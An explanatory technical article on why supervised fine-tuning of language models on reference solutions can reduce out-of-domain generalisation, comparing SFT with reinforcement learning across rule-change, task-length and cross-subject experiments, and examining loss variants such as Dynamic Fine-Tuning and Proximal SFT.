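# Why fine-tuning a language model on reference solutions can hurt its out-of-domain generalisation

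## How a language model is trained on reference solutions

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then on far less data for particular jobs such as answering questions or solving mathematical problems. A common method for this second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect problems with worked answers, called reference solutions, and adjust the model until it gives those answers a high probability. SFT usually raises scores on problems that resemble the training problems, which researchers call in-domain. Scores sometimes fall on out-of-domain (OOD) problems, which test the same task under altered rules, other subjects, or skills the model had before.

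### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, software draws a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The model thus defines a distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

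SFT works directly on these probabilities. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ prompts with reference solutions, it minimises the following loss, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, their survey of the field, describe as standard:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

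Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution $y$. The model assigns each solution token a probability given the problem and all earlier solution tokens. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, averaged over the dataset. The earlier tokens always come from the reference solution, not from the model's own output. Every token has the same weight in the sum, whether it is a result, an operator or a stylistic choice of word.

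Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses the same loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, describes two changes in SFT. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. They also typically lower the learning rate, which scales each parameter update, by a factor of ten to a hundred.

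Suppose the problem is "What is 3 × 4 + 5?" and the reference solution reads "Observe 12 + 5 = 17". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Observe | 12 | + | 5 | = | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the model | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Minus its natural logarithm | 4.61 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The bottom row adds up to about 5.3, which is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the solution. This means the model has roughly a one in 200 chance of writing exactly this text. Each training step uses the gradient of the loss to change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

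The model in this example can already do the sum. Nearly 90% of the NLL comes from the word "Observe", which involves no arithmetic. If the solution had opened with "So", which has a probability of 0.40, and continued with the same figures, the NLL would have been about 1.6. A high NLL therefore means that a text is unlike what a given model tends to write, though the text can still be correct.

### Where the solutions come from

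Many reference solutions are written by people for human readers, so they tend to be short, skip routine steps and leave out the false starts that came before the finished argument. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that open mathematics datasets commonly include a human-written solution for each problem.

Another kind of reference solution comes from stronger models, which write a long chain of thought (CoT), meaning reasoning written out before the answer, including exploration, checking and backtracking. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical recipe in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They took 20,480 mathematical questions from a public collection and had Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, write several responses to each, up to 16,384 tokens long. They kept only responses whose final answer passed an automatic check. Each response had a thinking part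 followed by a step-by-step summary, and they also made a short version of the data by deleting the thinking part.

Training one model on another's output in this way is called distillation. Lambert thinks it has largely replaced human writing as a source of SFT data, except for some of the hardest problems. He also estimates that datasets have grown from around ten million training tokens in Alpaca, a well-known dataset from 2023, to around ten billion in OpenThoughts 3, from 2025.

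The model being trained can also write its own reference solutions. Researchers sample several answers to each problem, discard those with a wrong final result and run SFT on the rest. According to *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026), this keeps the training text close to the model's own way of reasoning, which human-written solutions often don't match. However, it provides no solutions to problems the model never solves. Filtering by the final answer can also keep solutions that contain wrong steps, whether a model or a person wrote them.

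### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data is text from any other source. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates the difference with chess. Off-policy learning is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing one's own games without a coach, where the novice practises in positions they actually reach but the only feedback is a win or a loss at the end.

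In the strict sense, Lambert notes, on-policy data comes from the current model. Many researchers also use the term for text sampled from an earlier checkpoint, such as the model before training. Yang and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree and call a solution more on-policy the higher its likelihood under the base model, the model before fine-tuning. The looser senses can hide the fact that answers a model wrote before training are on-policy at the first step but become less so with every update, because the model changes while the stored answers stay the same.

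Reinforcement learning (RL), as researchers apply it to mathematical problems, uses on-policy data and needs no solution text, only a way to check the final answer. The model writes several complete responses to a problem, called rollouts. A checker gives each one a reward $r$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then raises the probability of rollouts that scored above the average of their group and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get a weight of +0.75 and the others −0.25. The objective is the average reward over problems and the model's own responses:

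$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Yang and colleagues show that the basic RL update becomes SFT if a fixed collection of correct solutions replaces the model's own samples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) note in *RL's Razor* that SFT still differs from RL in two ways: its text comes from outside the model, and it has no wrong answers to push the model away from. In RL, when every rollout in a group fails, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. On one set of olympiad-level problems, Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of groups contained no correct rollout at the start of training. For problems like these, a reference solution may be the only source of information about the right answer, which is a large part of why developers still want to use reference solutions.

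### Measuring distance and success

Much of the evidence on SFT concerns how far training moves a model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the distributions agree, and it generally changes when they swap places. Take a problem whose correct solutions follow one of two routes, algebra or geometry. The dataset splits evenly between them, while the model uses algebra 99% of the time. Then

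$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model}) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{data}) = 0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

The gap comes from the geometry solutions. KL(data‖model) averages over the dataset, where half the solutions use geometry, which the model almost never uses. KL(model‖data) averages over the model's own output, which is nearly all algebra, and algebra is common in the data. If the model stopped using geometry entirely, KL(data‖model) would become infinite, while KL(model‖data) would rise only to 0.69.

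SFT minimises forward KL, in which the data distribution comes first. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) show that the SFT loss equals the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model, plus a constant that depends only on the target. They also show that RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model minimises a reverse KL, in which the model comes first and the target is the starting model's distribution, adjusted to make rewarded answers more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues instead use KL to measure the distance between a model before and after fine-tuning, with the base model first and the average taken over prompts from the new task. A reported "small KL" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two distributions it compares, and in what order.

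Because sampling is random, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its expected pass@1 on that problem is 0.10 and its expected pass@16 is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 0.81. Pass@1 measures how often a single answer is correct. Pass@k with a large $k$ is closer to measuring whether the model can solve a problem at all, and Yang and colleagues used it this way to select 334 competition problems with a pass@128 of zero. Training that makes a model's answers more alike can raise pass@1 on some problems and remove the rare successes on others.

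### Three kinds of poor generalisation

The claim that SFT generalises badly can refer to a change of rules within one task. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test, where the prompt stated the new rule. A model should cope with this change if it had learned to read the rule and do the arithmetic, but not if it had memorised, by which Chu and colleagues mean producing near-exact copies of training examples.

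The claim can also concern transfer between subjects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examines whether gains in mathematics carry over to tasks such as science questions, programming and planning, and to those that need little reasoning, such as conversation. Its Transferability Index is positive when performance on other tasks improves along with performance in mathematics, and negative when performance on those other tasks falls.

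Other studies look for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before training. Chen and colleagues measure it as the drop in accuracy after training, averaged over tasks that the model was not being trained for. These tasks include two tests of safety behaviour, because fine-tuning often erodes it.

One of these outcomes can occur without the others. A model whose science score is unchanged after training on mathematics has transferred nothing and forgotten nothing, but it might still fail the card game when the value of a king changes. The same benchmark can also measure different outcomes, depending on the model's earlier training. Ren and colleagues run IFEval, a test of following instructions, on models with no previous instruction training, so a higher score afterwards shows a new ability. Shenfeld and colleagues run it on a model already trained to follow instructions,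 so a lower score shows forgetting. Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT with RL focus on whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it acquires new ones. Such results do not show how well training transfers, and good transfer to programming is not evidence that a model's safety training survived.

### Why the harm is surprising

SFT appears to give a model more to learn from than RL does. A reward of 1 indicates that an attempt succeeded, while a correct worked solution also shows which steps lead to the answer. Thinking Machines describes RL feedback as sparse because each attempt yields a fixed amount of information regardless of its length, while SFT provides a signal at every token.

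A solution's correctness may not determine whether training on it does harm. In their survey, Yu and colleagues cite work in which model-paraphrased solutions, some of them containing errors, made better training data than solutions constructed by hand. Similarly, every step of the reference solution in the arithmetic example was correct, but most of the loss came from one word that the model would not have chosen. SFT raises the probability of the entire text, so it also reinforces the text's wording, length and lack of mistakes.

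## How much is lost on new rules and new domains

In the best-known experiments on this question, Chu and colleagues trained one model further with either SFT or RL and tested it under rules it had not seen. Under every changed rule, SFT lowered the model's score and RL raised it. Later experiments showed similar losses when tasks grew longer and when the subject changed, but the size of the loss depended on the starting model, and some models improved instead.

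### Changed rules in a card game and a navigation task

The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts both text and images. In the card game GeneralPoints, the player makes 24 from four cards. The face cards all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Every test hand contained at least one face card, so the model had to calculate with card values it had not seen in training. The reference solutions listed the cards and their values and then gave the equation, with no reasoning before it.

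The second task, V-IRL, uses real street maps. The model reads directions such as "turn left to face east", receives a description or pictures of its surroundings, and chooses its next action. In training, it turned by naming one of eight compass points, but in the test it had to choose between left, right, slightly left and slightly right. The actions for walking forward and stopping stayed the same.

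Chu and colleagues first trained the model on each task with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows the percentage of hands solved in GeneralPoints and the percentage of individual steps correct in V-IRL, both under the new rules.

| Test under the new rule | Shared checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
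| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The largest drop, from 80.8% to 1.3%, may come mostly from the model's habit of answering in the format it learned in training. In one failure printed in the paper, the route began "turn right to face northwest" and the prompt listed the four relative turns. The model answered with a turn to the northwest, which had been the right format in training but was no longer an available action. The routes printed in the paper all begin with a turn, and two wrong attempts end an episode, so the drop probably doesn't show that the model lost its ability to work out directions. The RL figures count single steps, and in the image version neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the new rule.

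Changes in appearance gave a similar pattern. After training on black cards only, the model's score on red cards fell from 23.6% to 13.7% with SFT and rose to 41.2% with RL. For V-IRL, the model trained in New York and then navigated 18 routes in nine cities around the world. SFT lowered its success rate from 16.7% to 11.1%, a loss of only one route (from three to two), while RL raised it to 77.8% (fourteen routes).

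RL achieved its results on models that had first been trained with SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied it to the original model instead, every run on the card game failed. The model wrote long, unstructured replies, in one case a Python program to search for the equation, and the software could not extract an answer to reward. They concluded that SFT was necessary to stabilise the output format. But RL could not restore the lost performance when it started from a checkpoint that had been through so much SFT that it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new navigation rule.

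### What the rule-change experiments leave open

The SFT and RL runs used equal computation, but RL used much of it to generate responses, while SFT used all of it for updates. By the paper's compute formulas, the SFT runs trained on roughly three times as many tokens as the RL runs after the shared checkpoint. Some of the damage could therefore come from training for too long on a narrow set of short answers.

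Unlike SFT, RL also let the model try again when a checking program marked an answer wrong, up to five times in the card game. The test allowed retries too. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts in RL training on the text version, the gain under the new rule was 5.99 percentage points with ten attempts and only 0.48 with one. Much of RL's advantage therefore depends on the retries, though RL with a single attempt still avoided the loss that SFT caused. They also tried SFT on data that included wrong attempts and the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they attributed this to SFT itself rather than to the data. Later experiments with more varied training prompts call that conclusion into question.

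The card test may also be flawed. In both text prompts that the paper prints for the new rule, the instructions give the face cards values of 11, 12 and 13, but the output template still counts them as 10. If the real test prompts contained the same contradiction, a model with a strong tendency to use 10 would be more likely to follow the template instead of the new rule.

In the image version of the card game, SFT did not work well under the training rule. Ten more runs, which varied the learning rate and which parts of the model were frozen, never rose much above 30%, and more SFT made the model worse at recognising the cards. The drop from 11.2% to 5.6% may therefore reflect poor learning of the task as much as poor generalisation. The experiments also cover only one model and include no long CoT, so they don't show what happens when the reference solution shows how to apply the rule in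 the prompt.

### More questions in a single task

A task can also be out of domain because it is longer than the training tasks. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained agents (models that act over many steps) to answer several factual questions by searching Wikipedia. After each search, the agent writes a summary of what it has found and the software deletes the older text, so the summary must include everything the agent still needs.

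Both agents started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba. The RL agent trained only on tasks with two questions and received a reward for each exact answer. The SFT agent trained on records of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, working in the same format on tasks with one, two or three questions. Scores are the average number of correct answers per task.

| Questions per task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
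|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL agent | 0.410 | 0.709 | 0.976 | 1.120 | 1.630 | 1.870 | 1.900 |
| SFT agent | 0.300 | 0.433 | 0.648 | 0.626 | 0.088 | 0.027 | 0.000 |

The SFT agent was already behind on two-question tasks, so part of the gap has nothing to do with generalisation. But task difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason it collapsed from six questions onwards. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, using the same prompts but without the agent training, averaged 0.97 correct answers on eight-question tasks and 0.396 on sixteen-question tasks, and the SFT agent scored far below both figures. The RL agent did much better than the SFT agent, but its accuracy also fell, from about 35% on two-question tasks to 12% on sixteen-question tasks.

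A score of zero does not necessarily mean that the agent found no answers. The whole task scores zero if the agent makes an error in the formatting tags or gives the wrong number of answers. An agent that had only seen tasks with one to three questions could find several correct answers, list three of them and still score zero. The turn limit also changed, from 6 for tasks of up to four questions to 20 for longer ones, and the prompt states how many turns remain. The collapse appears exactly where the prompt starts to show larger numbers. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many failures were formatting errors, how much SFT data they used or how long they trained with SFT.

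RL training didn't guarantee success on longer tasks either. Search-R1, an agent that other researchers had trained by RL on single questions, averaged 0.452 correct answers on tasks with two questions, 0.064 with eight and 0.009 with sixteen. Its decline looks much like the SFT agent's, though the comparison isn't clean because Search-R1 keeps its full search history rather than a summary.

### From mathematics to other subjects

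In these experiments the task stayed recognisably the same. A broader test is whether training on mathematics changes performance in unrelated subjects, which Huan, Li and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined with twelve benchmarks. Four covered mathematics, four covered other reasoning, and four covered tasks that need little reasoning. For each group $g$ of four benchmarks, they averaged the relative change from the base model's score $b_i$ to the trained model's score $a_i$, then divided by the same average for mathematics:

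$$G_g = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(\frac{a_i}{b_i}-1\right), \qquad \mathrm{TI}_g = 100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

A model that improves by 50% in mathematics and declines by 10% elsewhere gets a Transferability Index (TI) of −20.

They first applied the index to models that other developers had published, along with a few of their own. All nine SFT models had a negative index on the non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3, although eight had a positive index on other reasoning tasks. Five of the six RL models had a positive index on the non-reasoning tasks. However, seven of the SFT models started from versions that had already had instruction training, and so had more ability to lose on such tasks, while every RL model started from a version without it. One pair avoids this problem because both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base. For that pair, the index was −56.6 after SFT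 and +38.9 after RL.

For a closer comparison, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they generated solutions with the larger Qwen3-32B and kept those with correct final answers. They made one version of the data with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on and another with it off. RL used the same problems and rewarded correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

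| Test | Base model | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a dialogue) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
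| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

SFT on mathematics raised scores on science and planning, and it slightly outperformed RL on planning. It lowered scores on programming, healthcare and all four non-reasoning tests. RL improved every score in the table, although the gain on IFEval was less than one point.

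Some of these scores are too low to reflect knowledge alone. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell true content from made-up content, so guessing should score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the scoring software could recognise. The large gains on ACPBench may also be due to answer format, since the base model's 10.7% is very low for multiple-choice questions. A model that no longer answers in the requested form is still a problem for developers, but it hasn't necessarily forgotten facts.

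The individual scores are also a better guide than the index. On the non-reasoning tests, the SFT model trained with thinking off had a higher average score than the one trained with thinking on (29.0% against 21.1%). But its index was much worse (−250.2 against −41.2), because the formula divides by the improvement in mathematics, which was very small for this model. The same small divisor gave it an index of +741.5 on other reasoning, almost entirely because of ACPBench.

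Both methods started from the same model and went through the same problems about one and a half times, but the amount of text and the size of the updates differed. RL drew 16 responses for each problem, about 1.1 million in total, while SFT used around 70,000 solutions, counting repeats. The learning rate for SFT was 50 times higher. Training length also matters, because Ren and colleagues reproduced the limited transfer with the same short schedule but found broader transfer when they trained for longer.

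SFT and RL differ in both their training signal and the source of their text, so this comparison can't show which difference causes the losses. Huan and colleagues added experiments on this point to the 2026 conference version of their work, and they conclude that on-policy training is the key to transfer, whether the signal comes from RL or supervised learning. If they are right, the losses come from imitating solutions the model didn't write, and a model can learn from a supervised signal and keep its other abilities as long as it generates the training text itself.

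### Results with other starting models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the mathematics comparison with a second starting model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same collection of problems and solutions by Qwen3-32B. After SFT, Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on many tests but improved on some that involved knowledge and planning, and it scored higher than the RL versions on GPQA-Diamond. RL had mixed effects too. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many of the tests outside mathematics, despite identical training data.

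RL's advantage is also smaller in other comparisons than in the early results. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that models trained only on mathematics get worse at non-reasoning tasks with either method. The loss is usually smaller with RL, but RL's gains outside mathematics are limited. For models that handle images as well as text, *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that neither method transferred clearly better to visual tasks that need little reasoning. On text-only tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, SFT improved on the base models and did slightly better than RL without prior SFT, which does not fit well with a general rule that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

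Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model, in which a language model chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. RL rewards every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT reinforces only those that appear in the solutions. Suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of problems, geometry on 40% and exhaustive search on 10%. Only algebra and search work on the training problems, and every reference solution uses algebra. In the idealised limit, SFT moves all the probability to algebra on related problems. RL removes geometry and keeps the other two in their original proportions, so search rises to about 17%. The RL model therefore improves on a new task that only search can solve, while the SFT model fails completely. Both models fail on a task that needs geometry.

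The result relies on strong assumptions, including that training continues until the probabilities settle and that the training problems share no features with one another. It fits the observation that RL can also cause forgetting, and it implies that the effect of SFT depends heavily on how well the teacher's strategies suit the student. Cheng and colleagues use this to explain why solutions from a Qwen model harmed the Gemma student more than the Qwen student. Their experiment alone can't confirm that explanation, because the Gemma student had already had instruction training and the Qwen student had not. Training Gemma on solutions from a larger Gemma model would help separate the effect of an unsuitable teacher from the effect of earlier instruction training.

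## How the training signal treats unlikely tokens

One proposed explanation for the drop in out-of-domain performance is the SFT loss. Reference solutions from another source contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and SFT makes its largest updates on those tokens. Several research groups have changed the loss so that unlikely tokens count for less, or so that their probabilities rise more slowly. These changes often help when the model is already strong in the subject, but some make unfamiliar material harder to learn.

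### SFT written as reinforcement learning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, began by writing the SFT gradient in the same form as the RL gradient. The gradient of the average reward in RL is an average over the model's own responses:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,]$$

For a problem $x$ with a single reference solution $y^*$, the SFT gradient is $-\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x)$, which involves no sampling. To turn it into an average over samples, Wu and colleagues write it as a sum over all possible responses. An indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ equals 1 for an exact copy of the reference and 0 for everything else. They then multiply and divide each term by $\pi(y\mid x)$, and a sum weighted by $\pi$ is the same as an average over the model's samples:

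$$\begin{aligned}
-\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x) &= -\sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\\
&= -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\\
&= -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y\mid x)}\;\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The minus sign is there because SFT minimises a loss while RL maximises a reward. Apart from that sign, the last line is an RL gradient with an extra weight of $1/\pi$, where the reward is 1 for an exact match with the reference solution and 0 for anything else, including a correct solution in different words.

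Wu and colleagues attribute much of SFT's poor generalisation to the weight $1/\pi$, which is very large when the model gives the reference a low probability. They argue that this makes updates too large and unstable. Because only exact copies of the reference earn a reward, the model then overfits to a few unlikely texts instead of learning something that carries over to other problems.

### How large the updates are

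The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the updates become large. The weight appears only because the formula now averages over the model's samples, and it cancels against the chance of drawing the reference. If the reference has a probability of 0.01, the model would write it about once in 100 samples and that sample would count 100 times, so on average the reference counts once, as in the original formula. Such large weights would make the gradient very noisy if SFT sampled responses and waited for a match, but SFT takes the reference straight from the dataset.

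The push on a single token is easy to calculate. The model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For a reference token $y$:

$$\pi_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}},\qquad \log\pi_y = z_y-\log\sum_v e^{z_v},\qquad \frac{\partial\log\pi_y}{\partial z_y} = 1-\pi_y$$

SFT therefore pushes the reference token's logit up with a strength of $1-\pi$, which never exceeds one, no matter how unlikely the token is. The effect on the model's parameters also depends on how they influence the logits, but the loss adds no factor that grows without bound.

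The comparison with RL does reveal a difference in emphasis. RL with the same exact-match reward would have no $1/\pi$ weight, so it would do much less with unlikely references. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method Wu and colleagues propose, brings this emphasis into SFT by multiplying the loss at each token by the token's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_{t}\mathrm{sg}(\pi_t)\,\log\pi_t,\qquad \pi_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

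Here sg stands for "stop gradient", so the software treats the multiplier as a constant when it computes the update. The push is then $\pi(1-\pi)$, the same as if training maximised the token's probability instead of its logarithm. Without the stop gradient, training would lower the probability of any reference token that started below about 0.37.

| Probability of the reference token | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
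|---|---|---|---|
| Push on its logit under SFT, $1-\pi$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Push on its logit under DFT, $\pi(1-\pi)$ | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The token with a probability of 0.01 gets about ten times as much push as the token at 0.9 under SFT, but about a ninth as much under DFT. In the earlier arithmetic example, "Observe 12 + 5 = 17", the word "Observe" receives 62% of the total push under SFT and 2% under DFT. More than half of the DFT push goes to the number 12, which had a probability of 0.60.

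DFT weights single tokens, although the derivation suggests weighting whole responses. Wu and colleagues also tried multiplying the loss by the probability of the whole solution. This probability is so small that training had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, averaged 15.92% before training and 15.75% after. The case for DFT therefore depends more on its experimental results than on the derivation.

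### Results of Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues trained five base models on 100,000 mathematical problems with worked solutions from the public dataset NuminaMath-CoT. They tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks and sampled 16 answers per problem. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Base model | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
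| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

SFT lowered the Qwen models' scores on some of the harder benchmarks. For example, on AIME24, the 2024 problems from an American invitational competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.68% before training, 2.48% after SFT and 8.56% after DFT. The benchmark has only 30 problems. With 16 answers to each, these scores correspond to about 32, 12 and 41 correct answers out of 480. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, repeated the experiment with a loss equivalent to DFT's and got 6.04%, 2.70% and 8.75%.

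All of these experiments train and test models on mathematics, so they don't show transfer to new rules or subjects. Wu and colleagues come closest to testing that transfer when they train on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, and then test on programming. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on HumanEval fell from 62.2% to 54.9% with SFT and rose to 67.7% with DFT.

Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence that unlikely tokens are the problem. They kept the ordinary SFT loss but left out every token with a probability below 0.2. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 38.16% on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 22.67% for ordinary SFT and 36.51% for the DFT-style loss. On the 1.5B model, they traced most of SFT's deficit to the least likely 10% of tokens. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens that still had very low probabilities after training were mostly connecting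 words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. This fits the idea that much of SFT's training goes into fitting an author's wording.

The dataset also affects the results. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for three epochs on better solutions, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. SFT reached 29.16% and DFT reached 38.19%. SFT on this data did almost as well as DFT on the original data.

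Some of DFT's advantage may also come from concentrating the model's probability on fewer tokens. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that DFT, if training continues long enough, puts all the probability on the most likely next token in the data. Both teams tested mathematics at temperature 1.0, so they sampled directly from the model's distribution. A model that gives less probability to poor tokens will make fewer random errors in a long solution, even if it has learned no new mathematics.

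Two results fit this explanation. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct answers, so that none of the wording came from another source, DFT reached 35.43% and ordinary SFT 23.97%. Li and colleagues got their strongest results on the same model by training only on the 10% of tokens to which it already assigned the highest probability. Repeating the mathematics tests while always choosing the most likely token would show how much of the gain remains.

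### Limiting the size of each change

Proximal SFT restricts how quickly a token's probability can rise. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took the idea from PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The method keeps a recent copy of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, and compares the current probability of each reference token with the copy's. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\right)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

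The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearer limit. Since every reference token counts as correct, only the upper limit has an effect, and the expression simplifies to $\min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon)$. Once a token's probability rises by more than a factor of $1+\epsilon$, its gradient is zero until the software refreshes the copy.

Zhu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.28 and refreshed the copy every eight steps. A token at 0.01 can then rise to about 0.0128 before its gradient stops, and it takes about 16 such rises to reach 0.5. A token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because its probability can't exceed 1. Right after a refresh, the gradient is the same as in ordinary SFT, so the model still learns unlikely tokens under Proximal SFT, but in smaller stages. Proximal SFT most often clipped words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of long CoT.

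Two instruction-tuned models were trained on long chain-of-thought solutions to mathematical problems, and the checkpoints with the best mathematics scores were chosen. The out-of-domain average covers seven tests, including tests of science and general knowledge, healthcare exams, and IFEval, which measures instruction following.

| Model and test | Base model | After SFT | After Proximal SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
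| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 37.98 | 47.99 | 46.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OOD average | 59.85 | 57.90 | 61.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, IFEval | 73.94 | 54.42 | 73.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 20.11 | 36.80 | 35.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OOD average | 52.70 | 50.49 | 59.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IFEval | 78.10 | 33.45 | 69.75 |

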